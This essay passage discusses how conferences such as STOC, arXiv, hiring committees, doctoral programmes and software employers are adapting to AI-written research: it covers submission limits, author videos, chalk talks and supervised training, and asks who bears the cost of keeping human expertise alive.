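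### Papers that an author can explain

STOC is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems. The organisers worried that such authors would give talks and then be unable to answer basic questions. The programme committee, the 99 researchers who choose the papers, therefore voted for new rules, which they describe as experiments, for the June 2027 meeting.

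STOC allows each author at most five submissions. Reviewers can see the authors' names, and the organisers post every submission publicly. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose how. Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author, visible on screen, explains the problem and the main ideas of the proof. Under the conference's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

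The video requirement does the most for expertise. Someone who gets a proof from AI and studies it until they can explain it for 25 minutes has learned something, so the rule can work even when AI did the research. But only one author has to understand the paper, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask a question. In the blog post *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow worries that judging papers by their videos will hurt authors who aren't native English speakers. The five-paper limit might also hurt students whose adviser writes many papers.

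Submissions to STOC rose despite the rules, though they might have risen more without them. STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and the organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 a reasonable guess for 2027. The public list showed 1,665, though the organisers then treated any paper without a video by 16 November as withdrawn. If one committee member watched each video, each member would spend about seven hours watching, which is manageable. Reading the papers is harder, since each member would have about 17 even if only one person read each paper.

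arXiv, the website where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before peer review, has a similar problem. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. From 1 October, each person may submit only two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

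arXiv's limit is easy to get around because, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out, it applies only to the author who submits a paper. Five researchers who always work together could post ten papers a month on arXiv by taking turns submitting, but they could send only five in total to STOC.

Avasthi (2026) objects to the limit of two papers a month because it makes how quickly science enters the record depend on how much time volunteers have. A researcher whose agents run analyses overnight may have more than two good papers a month, and Avasthi considers this human science as long as people choose the questions and judge the results. The limit also does little to protect expertise directly, since someone can follow it and still post two papers a month that they don't understand.

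Other conferences may copy STOC. The organisers of FOCS, another leading theory conference, are asking researchers whether to adopt submission limits, author videos and public posting in 2027. *FOCS community survey*, by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, also asks whether an incomprehensible explanation is reason enough to reject an otherwise strong result. The survey isn't binding and stays open until January 2027.

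### Hiring people who understand their work

One young mathematician quoted in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) asks how hiring committees will "know that I'm smart if an AI can replicate my papers". Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, recommends an answer proposed by a group of theoretical computer scientists. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. They would also test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands those works, for example through a "chalk talk" at the blackboard.

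Suppose one candidate has written four papers slowly and another has used agents to write 20. A committee that counts papers will prefer the second. Under the proposal, each candidate can submit only three, so the second candidate's other 17 would not count directly, but that candidate would still have more papers to choose from. If the quality of each paper were a matter of luck, the second candidate would have the best of the 24 papers 83% of the time. The committee would then have to ask both candidates to explain their work at a blackboard to find out who understands it.

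The July 2026 cut-off also favours older researchers. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2024 can offer a long list of papers written before AI could do so much of the work, which a student who started in 2026 will never have.

Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that the German and Dutch research funders already consider only a few publications per applicant, and that British universities' national evaluation works on the same principle. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers, although only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. This suggests that the limit is practical, but it doesn't show that the limit selects people who understand their work, because those committees could usually assume that a paper's author had thought of its ideas.

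Fortnow doubts some of the alternatives. Once committees use AI disclosures to judge candidates, candidates will write them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. Many recommendation letters now seem to be written by AI. An AI interviewer could check how well candidates understand their research, but Fortnow suspects that departments would be uncomfortable using one.

In October 2026, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss what else departments should reward. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends giving credit for turning an important AI-produced proof into readable mathematics, the kind of work Bessis says mathematicians have undervalued. It suggests that applicants could submit videos or other evidence that they can explain mathematics to different audiences. The group admits that such changes may temporarily give faculty more work.

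AI may soon learn to explain proofs well, and a well-written explanation would then reveal as little about its supposed author as a theorem does now. Etingof and Gerovitch would rely far more on talks, interviews and long conversations, and would count a theorem proved with heavy AI help as equal to one proved without it. Their approach should remain useful for longer, because a candidate who can answer unexpected questions at a blackboard has the knowledge, wherever it came from. But it takes more of the experts' time and could favour confident speakers.

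### When beginners should use AI

Etingof and Gerovitch, who both teach at MIT, would make similar changes to doctoral study. Students would specialise later, publish less hurriedly and take both oral and supervised written examinations. A thesis could be original in its question, its method or the connection it draws between known results, so it wouldn't have to contain the first proof of anything. This would remove one reason for students to hand their problem to AI, because they would no longer be competing with everyone who has a good model to prove something first.

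They also propose a small research group, led by a faculty member, that uses AI together. The group discusses a problem while students take notes. The leader then asks AI to respond to the notes, and different students check different parts of the response. Finally, the group writes up what it has learned and revises the document with comments from colleagues and AI. The students therefore think about the problem before they see AI's answer, and have to explain their part to others.

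In his September essay *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt worries that mathematicians are trying too hard to save their institutions. He says they should aim to produce and understand high-quality mathematics, and to produce high-quality mathematicians. He wants to keep learning seminars, chance conversations that lead to ideas, and students knocking on a professor's door. He thinks it absurd to expect the present system of journals and gatekeepers to survive, and he warns against plans that depend on AI companies losing interest in mathematics or running out of money.

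Litt and the two MIT mathematicians agree about most of this. Etingof and Gerovitch start with particular examinations and meetings that a department could introduce next year, while Litt starts with aims that can be used to judge them. By those aims, a department should keep an oral examination if it produces better mathematicians and drop it if students start training for it the way they now chase publications.

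Heidari and Mohseni have the strictest rule for beginners, and they apply it to every science. New researchers should look for their own methods, carry them out, and find and fix their own errors without AI until they are competent. Senior researchers decide when a beginner is competent enough to delegate more. The rule covers AI that does research tasks, so it doesn't forbid using AI as a tutor.

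The Trio experiment supports part of this rule, because the developers who had AI ran into fewer errors and then did worst on debugging questions. But nobody has compared students who work unaided for two years with students who use AI from the start and have to explain everything it does. Working unaided might teach basic skills better, while using AI might expose students to many more problems. Etingof and Gerovitch's research group seems a reasonable compromise, provided its members can already follow the mathematics well enough to check the AI's response.

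### What software employers test for

Software companies have more trouble finding out what applicants can do unaided. Since early 2024, more than 1,000 applicants to Anthropic have completed a take-home test in which they make a program run faster on a simulated chip. According to Anthropic's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), the company had to redesign the test with each new Claude model. Claude Opus 4 did better than most human applicants within the same time limit.

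Some employers have stopped trying to keep AI out of job interviews. *A proposal* (Seldo, 2026) describes how the design company Canva replaced an interview on the basics of computer science with one in which applicants must use AI. One engineering manager at Anthropic has stopped giving coding interviews on their team. Seldo proposes giving a junior applicant one AI that plays a customer and another that writes the code, then seeing whether the applicant works out what the customer needs.

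These interviews make sense for a company whose staff use AI all day. They may even reward judgement better than the old puzzles did. But they give students little reason to learn to program without AI, so the interviews do little to preserve that skill. If fields need people who can debug a program when agents fail, they will have to test for that ability some other way.

Interviews also don't create jobs for beginners. Seldo cites Anthropic's figures, according to which the share of juniors among the engineers it hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since 2025. If the company hired three times as many engineers overall, it took on as many juniors as before. Even then, juniors would have had more seniors to learn from but a smaller chance of being hired over someone with experience.

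Google's rule that human developers review all AI-written code at least keeps people reading programs. A company could go further and ask programmers to explain a change aloud before accepting it, much as STOC asks for a video. This would be easy to enforce, but it would take some of the time AI saved.

### Who bears the cost?

Suppose ten laboratories each have one beginner. Letting the beginner work without AI costs a laboratory $30,000 in lost output but eventually produces $60,000 worth of expertise, which all ten share equally. A laboratory that does this alone pays $30,000 and gets back $6,000. If all ten do it, each pays $30,000 and gets back $60,000, but any one of them would be $24,000 better off if it dropped out.

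A rule that binds everybody can solve this problem only if somebody can tell who is breaking it. STOC can count the papers under each name, and an examiner can watch a student analyse data. But nobody can see whether a researcher thought about a result before asking AI what it meant. Heidari and Mohseni therefore limit rules about how people work to courses, examinations and supervised training. Elsewhere, they test only whether people can defend the work.

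Disclosure is also hard to enforce. In *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, Gasarch (2026) notes that authors have no reason to lie to STOC about using AI, since reviewers apparently won't hold it against them. But Gasarch wonders what anyone should do with the information.

Supervisors can see whether a student is using AI, but they often have a reason to allow it, because their names are on the student's papers and AI produces papers faster. Heidari and Mohseni recognise that senior researchers gain more from working with AI than from the slow work of teaching. Examiners from outside the research group would help, because they gain nothing by passing a student who can't do the work.

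Another solution is to reward the people who do the work of keeping expertise alive. Heidari and Mohseni want universities to base promotions partly on what people's former students achieve independently. They want funders to pay for time spent mentoring and for work that explains results found by AI. A funder could do this without detecting anyone's use of AI. It would still have to decide how much to value teaching relative to new results, and a funder under pressure to cure a disease may not choose teaching.

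Etingof and Gerovitch compare mathematicians to a fire department, which society pays to stay ready for emergencies. Taxpayers fund fire departments because it's hard to protect one house without making its neighbours safer, and expertise also benefits people who don't pay for it. A town can estimate how many fires it will have, but nobody knows how often people will need a number theorist whom AI can't replace, so it's hard to say how many number theorists a government should pay for.

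The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, spreads the responsibility more widely, with recommendations for individuals, institutions, governments and companies. It asks mathematicians to decide whether and how to use AI in their research, and to take responsibility for keeping the discipline healthy. The recommendations are based on values such as named authors who answer for their results, proofs that people can understand without proprietary knowledge or equipment, and researchers' freedom to choose their own direction.

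For individuals, these values fit well with STOC's rules, since an author has to take responsibility for a paper. Companies would have to do more than release code that Lean accepts. If people can follow a proof only by asking the company's own model about it, the company hasn't met the drafters' standard. But the declaration isn't binding, and if a company takes a month to explain a result, a rival may announce it first.

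AI companies could pay for some of the work of explaining AI results. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were due to supply $2 million in AI credits for a Caltech competition to use AI on open problems. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* objects that mathematicians are left to check and explain such results without pay or credit. In cash, $2 million would employ ten mathematicians for a year at $200,000 each. The AI credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, so the same spending would employ fewer, but even $2 million is small compared with the several million dollars of computing that OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes.

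Company funding would also give the companies some influence over which results people study. They might prefer to fund explanations of their most famous proofs, even if a field would learn more from an obscure one. A levy distributed by independent funders would avoid this, but a government would have to impose it. Until then, most of the burden falls on the reviewers, supervisors and hiring committees who have agreed to spend more time finding out what people know.
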